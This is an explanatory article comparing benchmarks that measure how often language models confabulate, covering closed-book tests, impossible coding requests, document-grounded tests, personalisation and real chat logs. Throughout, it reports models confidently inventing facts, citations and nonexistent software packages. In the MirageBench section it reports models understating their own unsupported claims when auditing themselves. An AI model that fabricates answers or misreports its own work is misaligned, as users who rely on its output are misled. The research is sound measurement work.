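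The June and November figures use the same formula but different questions. Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, removed "saturated" questions, presumably those that nearly all strong models answered correctly. Artificial Analysis warns that this change lowered the index for most models, and that the drop doesn't mean they got worse.

This change should affect the hallucination rate less than the index, because removing a question that a model answered correctly changes neither the numerator nor the denominator of its hallucination rate. If the removals were the only change, the new question set probably explains little of the gap between GPT-5.5's 86% and Gemini 4 Carbon's 4.2%. Comparing the same models on both versions would measure the effect properly.

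The published rates are easier to interpret alongside accuracy. In the table below, the last column and any figure marked with an asterisk are calculated from published figures.

| Model | Version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate (wrong over not-correct) | Wrong over all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1, at launch | 39% | 81% | about 49% |
| Grok 4 | 1, at launch | 39% | 64% | about 39% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1, at launch | 16% | 26% | about 22% |
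| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 86% | about 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | about 57%* | about 12% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | at least 45% | 4.2% | at most 2.3% |

The calculation combines GPT-5.5's accuracy from an earlier Artificial Analysis results page with its hallucination rate from the blog post, so it assumes that both were measured under similar settings. Even so, the table suggests that GPT-5.5 gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 despite its higher hallucination rate, because it answered more questions correctly and had fewer left on which to guess.

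Claude Fable 5.2 is a starker case. At its highest setting, it leads the current ranking on both accuracy (79%) and the index (67). The difference between those two numbers is the share of questions it answered wrongly, about 12%. Those wrong answers make up about 57% of the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly, and this is its hallucination rate (between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding). Gemini 4 Carbon abstains far more readily when it doesn't know. It would be equally misleading to call the Claude model unreliable because of its hallucination rate or the most reliable because of its index score.

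Press reports often leave out the denominator of a hallucination rate. Voss describes Gemini 4 Carbon as hallucinating 4.2% of the time on factual questions, but the 4.2% covers only the questions that it didn't answer correctly. The same article places the model among those with at least 45% accuracy, so it gave wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all questions. arrowtsx.dev likewise says that GPT-5.5 hallucinates three times more than GLM-5.2. That is true of the hallucination rates, but comparing the shares of all questions that the two models got wrong also requires GLM-5.2's accuracy, which the post doesn't give. If it were 30%, GPT-5.5's share would be slightly less than twice GLM-5.2's.

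The launch data don't support a simple link between model size and hallucination rate, although the models' immense size is the blog post's explanation for the high rates. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate, but their hallucination rates were not consistently lower or predictable from size. Very small models can also have low rates. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on an earlier results page from Artificial Analysis, at 1%. A model of that size probably knows few of the answers, in which case it must have abstained on nearly every question.

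### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because most benchmarks give a wrong answer and an abstention the same score of zero. They prove that abstaining is never the best strategy under such grading, however unsure the model is, because at least one possible answer always has some chance of being right. Of the ten influential benchmarks they checked, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions, an abstention could still get 3 or 4 points and a fair answer containing hallucinations 5 or 6.

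Comparing models by accuracy alone can favor the one that confabulates more, as two OpenAI models show. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess. After this instruction, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its confabulation rate, measured as wrong answers out of all questions, nearly quadrupled to 76.7%. Only about 9% of its additional attempts were correct, so it had mostly been right to abstain.

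The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The model reads that it should answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50%, the penalty is 1 point, and a model that is 60% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, and the same answer loses 0.6 points on average. (The 2025 preprint gives this penalty as 2, apparently by mistake, and the *Nature* paper uses 3.) A threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9 points.

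The Omniscience Index penalizes wrong answers as much as the 50% threshold does, but its instructions say only that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, not how much better. A model that often declines to answer and one that often guesses could therefore both be following the instructions reasonably.

To test the proposal, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a simple method for reducing confabulation. In this method, the model answers each question twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. When the question didn't mention scoring, the method cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of all questions to 14%, but reduced its accuracy from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for the other three models too, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the method.

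The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question, framed as a reward for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty for wrong answers. The method now improved every model's score at all four penalties they tried (0, 1, 3 and 9). At a penalty of 0, where there is no reason to abstain, the model chose the better of its two answers instead. The models also abstained more as the penalty rose, though not enough. Without the method, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

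### Objections to the proposal

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could therefore learn to abstain when a question mentions penalties but keep guessing in ordinary conversation. They also concede that the right penalty varies, since making up what an acronym stands for does less harm than making up a lift's weight limit. They reply that stating a threshold at least makes the grading clear, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary.

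Sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstained is crude. A hedged guess fits none of the categories well, and a date wrong by a day counts the same as one wrong by a century. Kalai and colleagues accept this, but argue that three categories are better than the two that most benchmarks use.

A more basic objection is that grading may only partly explain overconfidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that benchmarks reward guessing, but argues that training on human feedback also contributes, because it can reward confident replies whether or not they are correct. It adds that models have no mechanism for distinguishing their own ignorance from ambiguity in the question. If so, new scoring rules would remove only one source of overconfidence.

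The experiment shows that the new scoring would favour a method that reduces confabulation. Because it changed the instructions and not the training, it can't settle whether training models against such scores would make them confabulate less in everyday use. That seems to be the most important open question for the proposal.

### Requests that no model can fulfil

Dividing a model's wrong answers by all its responses that were not correct, including abstentions, gives a rate that is hard to compare between models, because each model fails on a different set of questions. Researchers can avoid this by asking for things that don't exist, so that every model is tested on the same questions it cannot answer. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) does this for programming, with 270 requests that no program could satisfy and 91 similar requests that a program could. Some of the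 impossible requests, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory, break a mathematical law. Others name a software package that nobody has published.

The 17 models tested have publicly available weights and range from 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. The hallucination rate, here the share of all 270 impossible requests that led to ungrounded code or claims, ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B, and was 54% across all the models. Of the responses to these requests, 31% were refusals and the remaining 15% were sound answers, such as code that corrected a misspelled package name. Only one of the 1,547 responses to the solvable requests was a wrongful refusal.

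One request was for help with a package called dotenv-vault-lite, which doesn't exist. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models failed on this request. Such inventions are a security risk because an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name and wait for developers to install it.

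Dasu and colleagues also sorted the hallucinations by how the model behaved:

- 66% were confident fabrications, with no warning to the user;
- 19% warned that the request might be impossible, but supplied the code anyway;
- 13% quietly solved a different problem;
- 1.5% were empty, repetitive or otherwise unusable.

Confident fabrication was the most common kind of hallucination for every model, though the test didn't count other dysfunctions. It also most clearly fits the broad definition of confabulation, since a model that warns the user isn't straightforwardly presenting the code as fact. Counting only confident fabrications would lower the overall rate from 54% to roughly 36% of impossible requests. These shares are approximate, because the model judge and a human agreed on the type of behaviour in only 67% of the hallucinations they both labelled, but they agreed in 94% of cases on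 whether a response was a hallucination, a refusal or a correct answer.

Hallucination rates fell more with model size on some requests than on others. On theoretical impossibilities, the rate fell from 84% for models of up to 7 billion parameters to 32% for those of 80 billion or more. On plausible but nonexistent packages and features, it fell only from 88% to 61%. A model can work out that a request contradicts a well-known theorem, but it can't tell from a well-chosen package name that the package is fictional. The smaller models ran in a compressed form that may have made them worse, so size may not explain the whole difference. The study also included no closed models, such as GPT or Claude.

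The hallucination rate also varied with how requests were worded. It was 64% for requests that sounded like routine work for internal documentation and 43% for those that sounded like they came from someone learning the programming language. Each request appeared in only one wording, so differences between the requests themselves could explain part of this gap. The choice of request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of model explained 15%. No model hallucinated on ten of the 270 requests, while at least 16 of the 17 did on 33 others, so a different selection of equally impossible requests could have produced a very different overall rate.

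## Testing answers that must come from a supplied text

In a document-grounded test, researchers give the model one or more documents and tell it to answer from them alone. This makes it easier to write questions that no model can answer, like Dasu and colleagues' impossible requests, because researchers can ask about anything the documents leave out. Many companies use language models this way, for example to answer questions about contracts. Unlike in a closed-book test, the model doesn't have to remember the facts, so one might expect it to confabulate much less.

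### Invented answers and missed answers

The test needs ordinary questions, which the text answers, and trap questions, which it doesn't. The right reply to a trap question is that the text doesn't contain the answer. Researchers count how often the model invents an answer to a trap question and how often it declines to answer an ordinary one. They need both counts because a model could keep the first at zero by never answering, or the second at zero by always answering.

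Lech Mazur's *confabulations*, a public benchmark on the code-sharing site GitHub, uses both counts. Mazur gave models articles too recent to be in their training data, then asked 201 trap questions and 2,612 ordinary ones. A person checked that each trap question had no answer in the text. The leaderboard ranks entries by the average of the two rates. At its last update, in August 2025, it had 66 entries, some of them the same model at different settings.

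| Model | Invented answers (share of trap questions) | Refusals (share of ordinary questions) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 10.9% | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.0% | 20.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning | 2.5% | 31.7% | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 38.1% | 3.5% | 20.8% |

GPT-5 came first overall when invented answers and refusals counted equally, although it invented answers about four times as often as Claude Opus 4.1. If an invented answer counted three times as much as a refusal, Claude Opus 4.1 would score slightly better.

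These two counts miss wrong answers to ordinary questions, which are neither refusals nor responses to trap questions but are confabulations under the broad definition. Mazur also warns against treating the figures as typical rates, because every trap question on the list had already led at least one model to confabulate.

### Documents built from the answers

It takes a lot of work to confirm that a long text doesn't contain an answer. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, avoided this problem by generating documents from a database of known facts. A program fills the database with invented entities and facts about them, and templates turn the records into readable documents. Since every fact in the documents comes from the database, the program can look up the correct answer to each question and identify the questions that have none. No language model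 writes the documents or grades the replies. The program can also generate a new set of documents at any time, so models can't have seen the material in training.

Some questions ask for a fact from one document. Others require the model to combine information from several documents, for example by counting or adding. The trap questions ask about an entity that appears in none of the documents, or about a detail missing from a particular document. Roig's fabrication rate is the share of trap questions for which the model invents an answer.

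The study covers 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with between 1 billion and 480 billion parameters. Roig, of Kamiwaza AI, tested them with documents totalling about 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and 32,000 of them make roughly 24,000 English words. Roig used four temperature settings and three kinds of hardware, and ran each configuration eight times. The models processed 172 billion tokens in all, about 99% of them input. The total is so large mainly because the models read the same long documents repeatedly, so it doesn't mean that the questions were equally varied.

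At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate, 1.19% of trap questions, and Granite 4.0 H Tiny had the highest, 78%. The median was about 26%, which Roig rounds to 25%. Roig writes that 17 of the 35 models exceeded 25%, but 20 did according to the study's model-by-model figures. Only seven models stayed below 10%.

These are all best-case figures. For each model, Roig chose the temperature and hardware that gave the lowest rate, and an ordinary user would have no way of knowing which settings those were. Taking the lowest of several noisy measurements also makes every model look a little better than it is.

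The denominator matters here too, because most questions people ask about a document probably have an answer in it. If a share q of questions have no answer in the document, and a model invents answers to a share f of those, the inventions make up q × f of all its replies. With f at 25%, that would be 1% of replies if one question in 25 had no answer, and 10% if two in five had none. Roig measured f, but q depends on what users ask, so no benchmark can provide it. Wrong answers to questions that the document does answer would add to the total.

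The study also shows that a model can be good at finding facts and still often invent them. GLM 4.5 Air invented answers to 3% of the trap questions, and Llama 3.1 70B to 50%. A test with only ordinary questions would have missed this difference, because the two models correctly answered almost the same share of single-document questions, 91% and 90%.

### Length, temperature, model and hardware

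Fabrication generally increased with document length. Of the 26 models that Roig tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 19 had a higher best-case fabrication rate with the longer documents, and the median change was a rise of just under 4 percentage points. All 11 models that could also handle 200,000 tokens had higher rates at that length than at 32,000, but the increases varied widely. Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B's rate rose from 7% to 10%, while GLM 4.6's rose from 7% to 70%.

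The lowest rate of any model rose from 1.19% at 32,000 tokens to 3.19% at 128,000 and 10.25% at 200,000. The last increase is partly due to a change in which models were tested. Five models had rates below 10% at 128,000 tokens, but Roig could test only one of them, Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B, at 200,000, because the other four don't support texts of that length. Qwen's rate was 8% at 128,000 tokens, so it rose by only about two percentage points.

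Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each next word. At zero, it always picks the most likely word, and people who want factual answers often choose this setting. Roig compared temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1 across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Fabrication was lowest at zero in 42 combinations and at one of the higher temperatures in 48. Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models.

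That conclusion seems wrong, because zero was only one of four settings. If temperature had no effect, zero would come out best about a quarter of the time, but it did so almost half the time. Zero therefore did slightly better in this comparison, though the differences were often small. However, models working with long documents got stuck repeating themselves until they reached the length limit more often at temperature zero. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of its responses at temperature zero and in 2% at temperature one.

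The choice of model affected the fabrication rate far more than temperature did, and size explained only part of the difference between models. At 32,000 tokens, the Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had fabrication rates of 40%, 50% and 27%. Roig argues that a model's family predicts its rate better than its size does, and that resistance to fabrication comes mainly from training. The claim about training looks stronger than the claim about family, because updates within a family could change the rate about as much as switching to another family would. DeepSeek V3 had a rate of 26%, and its successor, V3.1, had 6%. Qwen3 4B had a rate of 57%, and an updated version of the same size had 25%. Rates in the GLM family ranged from 1% to 16%, and the most recent version, GLM 4.7, had the highest.

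Hardware made little difference to fabrication rates. When Roig ran seven models at temperature zero on Nvidia and AMD chips, their rates differed by at most 2.6 percentage points, and two Nvidia servers differed from each other by almost as much. DeepSeek V3.1 was an exception. At 32,000 tokens, its rate was about 14% on AMD chips and 6% on Nvidia chips. Roig suspects that different versions of the software that runs the models caused the gap. If so, a published rate can more than double without any change to the model.

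### Summaries

Researchers can also ask a model for a summary and check it for anything the source doesn't support. Summaries need no trap questions, because the model decides what to state and has many chances to add something unsupported. The best-known ranking of models on this test comes from Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents. Vectara gives each model several thousand articles, one at a time, and tells it to summarise using only the passage, infer nothing, and keep the summary to at most 20% of the original length. A model that can't summarise a text should reply with a set sentence saying so.

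A second model, HHEM, then compares each summary with its article and scores it from 0 (no support in the article) to 1 (full support). Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination, and a model's hallucination rate is the share of its completed summaries that do. Refusals don't count, so a model could lower its rate by refusing the hardest articles. To guard against this, Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarised, and its main chart leaves out models that summarised fewer than 95%.

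Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* originally used short documents. By late 2025 the leading models had similar scores near the top, so the company replaced the 1,000 old articles with more than 7,700 new ones. These are up to 32,000 tokens long and cover ten fields, including law, medicine and finance. About half are technically demanding, such as a passage from an electronics manual about which input pins determine how a device starts up.

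Hallucination rates on the new set were much higher. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 were all above 10%, and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%. Gemini 3 Pro is a much stronger model than Flash-Lite on most tasks, so general ability is a poor guide to faithful summarising.

Harder documents probably account for much of the increase, since rates in the new set were higher for complex articles than for simple ones. But Vectara changed the instructions at the same time, and the old leaderboard had used an earlier version of the detector, HHEM-2.1, at least some of the time. Comparing a model's old and new scores therefore can't isolate the effect of the documents.

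Rates also rose with article length. This is harder to interpret, because longer articles allow longer summaries, and a response-level rate like Vectara's tends to rise with response length.

The detector also makes mistakes. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* tested a later version, HHEM-2.3, on several sets of texts that already had labels. On MeetingBank, one of these sets, it caught 59% of the hallucinated responses when the source text was short and 73% when it was long. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated responses it caught and the share of sound responses it passed, was 78% for short texts and 86% for long ones, so it must have wrongly flagged about 3% of sound responses to short texts and 1% of those to long ones.

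False alarms at that level could give a model that never hallucinated a rate of 1% to 3%, close to Flash-Lite's 3.3%, which would be a serious problem for comparing the best models on the leaderboard. Missed hallucinations lower the measured rate and matter more for models with high rates. The detector may perform differently on the leaderboard's articles, so these figures can't simply be used to correct the published rates, but they suggest that small gaps between models near the top mean little.

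### Inventing facts about the user

The supplied material can also be a few facts about the user. Some chatbots remember such facts between conversations and use them to personalise their replies. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured how often models go beyond what they have been told. Their benchmark, MirageBench, gives models three facts about each of 150 fictional users. One user is a software engineer in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over the morning coffee. The models did six tasks for each user, including choosing a birthday gift, writing a letter of recommendation and describing the user's home.

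A model judge, Claude Opus 4.7, split the responses into 143,616 claims about the users and sorted each into one of four categories:

- grounded, if the user had said it;
- reasonable, if it followed from the facts by one common-sense step;
- stereotype, if it came from assumptions about a group, such as the idea that software engineers have modern apartments;
- fabricated, if nothing supported it.

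The over-inference rate is the share of all claims that are stereotyped or fabricated. Across the 12 models, it ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B. On average, 31% of claims were fabricated and 10.5% were stereotyped. The judge checked only whether the three facts supported a claim, so a correct guess about a user's home still counted as over-inference. The rate therefore corresponds to the "unsupported" half of the broad definition of confabulation.

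To check the judge, a person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing its verdicts. The person and the judge agreed on whether there was over-inference in 95% of these claims. Sun and colleagues used only one human annotator, so they couldn't measure how often two people would have agreed.

A more serious doubt is whether all these claims are confabulations. The over-inference rate was 58% when the user asked the model to describe what it thought their home looked like, and 27% when the user asked for a gift idea. A description of a home the model has never seen is a guess, and the user asked for one. The instructions also told the models to be specific and personalised. Sun and colleagues count such claims anyway, arguing that a real system knows no more than the user has revealed, but they accept that the rates for tasks that demand guesses are upper bounds. The letter of recommendation,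 with a rate of 48%, is a clearer case of confabulation, because a letter that credits someone with "exceptional leadership" presents an invention as fact to a reader who may rely on it.

When the researchers simply asked the models to list what they could infer from the three facts and explain why, between 0.7% and 4.6% of the inferences were incorrect, depending on the model. These rates are much lower than the earlier figures for unsupported inferences. Incorrect and unsupported inferences aren't the same, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the type of request has a large effect.

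Sun and colleagues also had each model audit its own responses, using the same four categories. Models that reported lower over-inference rates tended to receive higher rates from the judge. Qwen3-8B reported the lowest rate, 13%, but the judge gave it the highest, 49%. Kimi-K2.5 reported the highest, 58%, and the judge gave it 43%, close to the average. The rank correlation between the two sets of rates was −0.60, where −1 means exactly opposite orders and 0 means no relationship.

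With only 12 models, this correlation is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so the data are also compatible with no relationship. Each model also extracted its own list of claims for the audit. GPT-5.5 listed almost three times as many claims per response as the judge did, so the two rates measure somewhat different things. The safer conclusion is that one can't choose the more reliable of two models by asking each how much it invents.

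A model's audit can still be useful for comparing that model's responses. Sun and colleagues tested how well the audits identified responses in which the judge found more over-inference than usual. The models scored between 0.58 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance.

Unsupported claims can also persist once a model has stored them. In a small pilot with two fictional users, models updated a written memory over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 recorded that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle" and kept the entry after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The researchers found no case of a model withdrawing an inference because a later message contradicted it, although the instructions allowed this. If larger studies confirm the result, this failure would fit Watson and Hessami's idea of a dysfunction better than most benchmark errors do, because it lasts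 beyond a single answer.

### Does every model do it?

These tests support the claim if "most common" means that every tested model confabulates. All 35 models in Roig's study invented answers to some trap questions, and so did all 66 entries on Mazur's leaderboard, where the lowest rate was 2.5%. MirageBench's results also support it, although some of its claims are guesses that the models were invited to make.

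The claim is weaker if it counts only models that confabulate often enough to impair their use. Using Roig's best-case rates at 32,000 tokens, all 35 models would qualify if the threshold were 1% of trap questions, 33 at 5%, 28 at 10%, 20 at 25% and three at 50%. None of these thresholds is obviously right, since errors on 5% of such questions might be tolerable in a tool for searching old newsletters but not in one for checking drug doses.

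None of this evidence covers the newest closed models, which their developers offer only as a service. Roig tested only open-weight models. Mazur's leaderboard includes closed models, but none released after August 2025, and Vectara's launch figures are only a few months newer. MirageBench includes GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but all three have successors.

Guessing how the successors would do is risky. Gemini 4 Carbon readily abstains in closed-book tests, and this tendency might carry over to trap questions about a document. But newer models aren't always better at this, as GLM 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro show. Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model never confabulates. If its errors were independent, a model that invented answers to 1% of trap questions like Mazur's would have about a 13% chance of inventing none across all 201.

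## Measuring confabulation in conversations and everyday use

Researchers chose many of the questions in these tests because they are hard for models, so the resulting rates don't measure how often ordinary users encounter confabulations.

Measured hallucination rates can differ greatly between benchmarks. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that OpenAI's GPT-5 models can hallucinate at a rate of about 1% on LongFact, a benchmark that asks for long answers about well-documented topics, even without web search. On their own benchmark, which has harder questions, GPT-5 with reasoning averaged 65%, also without search.

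As with questions about documents, the rate that a user meets depends on what the user asks. If a share wₖ of someone's questions are of type k, and the model confabulates on a share rₖ of those, the overall rate is

R = Σ wₖ rₖ.

Suppose a model confabulates on 60% of very hard questions and 2% of all others. Someone who asks a very hard question one time in 20 will get a confabulation in about 5% of answers. For a specialist whose questions are very hard half the time, the rate will be 31%.

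Conversations also differ from test questions in form. People ask follow-up questions, chatbots write several paragraphs at a time, and many chatbots can search the web. Some researchers have therefore built tests that are more like conversations, while others have graded real conversations.

### Hard questions with follow-ups

Fan and colleagues' HalluHard benchmark starts from 950 questions, with 250 each about law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. In one of the legal questions, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse. A witness wants to testify that the mechanic talked about visiting his mother 1,000 miles away the night before the alleged assault, and the model has to decide whether the testimony is admissible.

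After the model answers, a second language model plays the user by reading the conversation and writing a follow-up question. It does this again after the next answer, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

An automated grader built on GPT-5-mini picks out individual claims, searches for the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or if the source doesn't support what the model wrote. For example, one model wrote that the SimpleQA benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, and correctly cited the paper that introduced it. Checking only that the paper existed would have missed the error, since the paper is real but asks for questions whose answers don't change over time.

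This test is strict because it counts a true statement attached to the wrong source as a hallucination. Such a statement is unsupported but not false, which still fits the broad definition of confabulation. The rate covers only claims with a citation.

Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the grader looks for invented packages, functions and function arguments instead, and a single invention fails the whole response. HalluHard's average is therefore the mean of three claim-level rates and one response-level rate. It may be useful for ranking models, but it is neither a share of claims nor a share of responses, so the figures for each subject are easier to interpret.

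To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 questions from each of the three subjects with citations and checked up to five claims per response. They used all 200 programming questions. Without search, the average confabulation rate ranged from 54% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning to 85% for GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model. These results date from February 2026, and developers have released stronger models since.

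On HalluHard, larger models hallucinated less within each family. The average hallucination rate was 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Claude Opus 4.5. The pattern was less consistent on AA-Omniscience, probably in part because its denominator leaves out correct answers, whereas HalluHard divides by all the claims it checks.

### What web search changed

Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without search, GPT-5.2 with reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5.

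| Subject and unit | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law (claims) | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers (claims) | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines (claims) | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming (responses) | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

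Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. But the rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on law and for Opus 4.5 on programming, by amounts small enough to be due to chance.

Search reduced bad references proportionally more than it reduced unsupported content. On the research questions, the share of claims with a bad reference fell from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2 and from 39% to 7% for Opus 4.5. The share with content the source didn't support fell from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2 and from 84% to 30% for Opus 4.5. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found, so a model could find the right paper and still have to guess its details.

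Opus 4.5 also cited encyclopedic sources more often, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains why the two models' rates of unsupported content differ. If so, some of Opus 4.5's advantage comes from choosing sources that are easier to report accurately, and that advantage might shrink for a user who insists on original research.

### How early errors carry over

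In the subjects that require citations, hallucination rates rose as conversations went on. A model's input includes all its earlier answers, and Fan and colleagues argue that the model starts to build on its own mistakes. They found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers came up again later in the conversation.

This shows that errors carry over, but not how much of the rise they cause. Later answers also respond to different questions, which may be narrower or more technical than the first. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the questions. Users typically begin by asking for a whole program and then ask for help with one function, which gives the model fewer chances to confabulate. A cleaner test would correct the model's first answer in half the conversations and then ask the same follow-up question in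 all of them.

Fan and colleagues also tested models on 350 short questions about artworks and papers that were either invented for the test or real but obscure. Models abstained more often when the item was invented and answered wrongly more often when it was real. This may be because an obscure item appears a few times in the training data, which is enough to prompt a guess. Trap questions about invented things may therefore be easier for models than many questions that people ask.

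The models also abstained far more on these short questions than in long, open-ended answers. A closed-book test could therefore overstate how often a model abstains when it writes several paragraphs. In a long answer, a model could leave out details it is unsure of, but the high rates on HalluHard suggest that models often don't.

### Grading real conversations

HalluHard uses simulated users and deliberately hard questions. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, instead graded real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and language models from April to August 2023.

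They kept only English conversations in which the user sent exactly two messages, and removed toxic ones and those with very short or very long messages. They also dropped whole groups of requests for stories or code, which are hard to grade objectively. That left about 25,600 conversations, from which they chose 400 in proportion to the size of each topic. Three people independently labelled the first 200, and one of them labelled the rest.

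Of the 400 conversations, 163 (40.8%) contained at least one hallucination. Of the 800 replies, 251 (31.4%) did. The annotators sorted these replies into three types:

- 157 conflicted with established facts (19.6% of all replies);
- 85 conflicted with the user's message (10.6%);
- 9 conflicted with the rest of the conversation or with themselves (1.1%).

The rate was highest for maths and number problems, at 60% of replies.

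Some of these replies wouldn't count as confabulations under the broad definition. When one user asked how to make amphetamines, the model described the drug instead. The annotators labelled this a hallucination because it didn't address the request, but it looks more like an evasion. If only conflicts with facts count, the rate is about 20% instead of 31%. The rate under the broad definition is probably between the two, because a reply that misreports the user's own text would also be a confabulation. It's also debatable whether the mathematical errors count, since Fan and colleagues class faulty reasoning separately from hallucination.

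The 251 hallucinated replies came from 163 conversations, so 88 conversations must have had two and 75 must have had one. If errors in the first and second replies were independent, only about 39 conversations would have had two. The higher number is what we'd expect if early errors carry over into later replies, but also if some users ask two hard questions on the same topic.

Every model in the collection is more than three years old, so 31% can't be taken as the rate for today's chatbots. The filters also excluded code, fiction and long conversations, all of which are common uses of chatbots. Repeating the study with recent conversations would be useful, although the grading takes a lot of human work.

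### The same questions every day

Grading each answer once doesn't show whether a chatbot would give the same answer the next day. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested this by putting the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from the benchmark. In the first phase, staff graded by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

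The staff compared the answers with their own benchmark answers and scored them on five criteria: factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, whether the information was current, consistency, and balance on questions that matter to democracy. Only the first directly measures confabulation, though the others overlap with it.

The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main misinformation associated with the more sensitive topics. But they sometimes presented old information as current, or missed a change in a policy or a figure. Several also gave a single answer to questions on which England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules. In a few cases a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped answering coherently.

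Whether these failures are confabulations again depends on the definition. The broad definition includes giving last year's benefit rate as this year's, because the chatbot presents a false statement as fact. Fan and colleagues would put errors caused by outdated training data in a separate category. An answer that is correct in England but not in Scotland is even harder to classify, because whether it misleads depends on where the user lives.

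If a chatbot answers a question wrongly on Sunday and correctly on Monday, the error counts as confabulation under a definition that requires errors to be arbitrary, but not under one that requires them to persist. The change may come from randomness in the model, but the developer may also have updated the chatbot overnight, or a web search may have found a better page. Asking the question several times on the same day would help to separate these causes.

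For someone who asks only once, the cause matters less than how often the answer is wrong. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on one day in ten, a test on a single day has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Ten weeks of daily answers, about 70 for each question, would almost certainly reveal it. But however often they are repeated, 22 questions can't represent everything people ask a chatbot.

### Error rates on ChatGPT traffic

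Developers are best placed to measure everyday confabulation because they have the conversations. The most direct figures come from a 2025 OpenAI chart of errors in real users' ChatGPT conversations with web browsing on. For GPT-5 with reasoning, 4.5% of claims were incorrect and 4.8% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. Without reasoning, the figures were 9.6% and 11.6%. Both versions did better than the older models on the chart, o3 and GPT-4o.

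Later figures show that such numbers are not robust. The website Aigazine, reporting on the system card for GPT-5.2 (the document in which a developer describes a model's safety tests), gives error rates for three OpenAI models on thousands of prompts designed to resemble ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made errors in 0.8% of claims, and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. Aigazine also gives new figures for GPT-5 with reasoning, so that model's results can be compared across several tests.

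| Test of GPT-5 with reasoning | Incorrect or unsupported claims | Responses with an error |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT production traffic, browsing on | 4.5% | 4.8% (major errors) |
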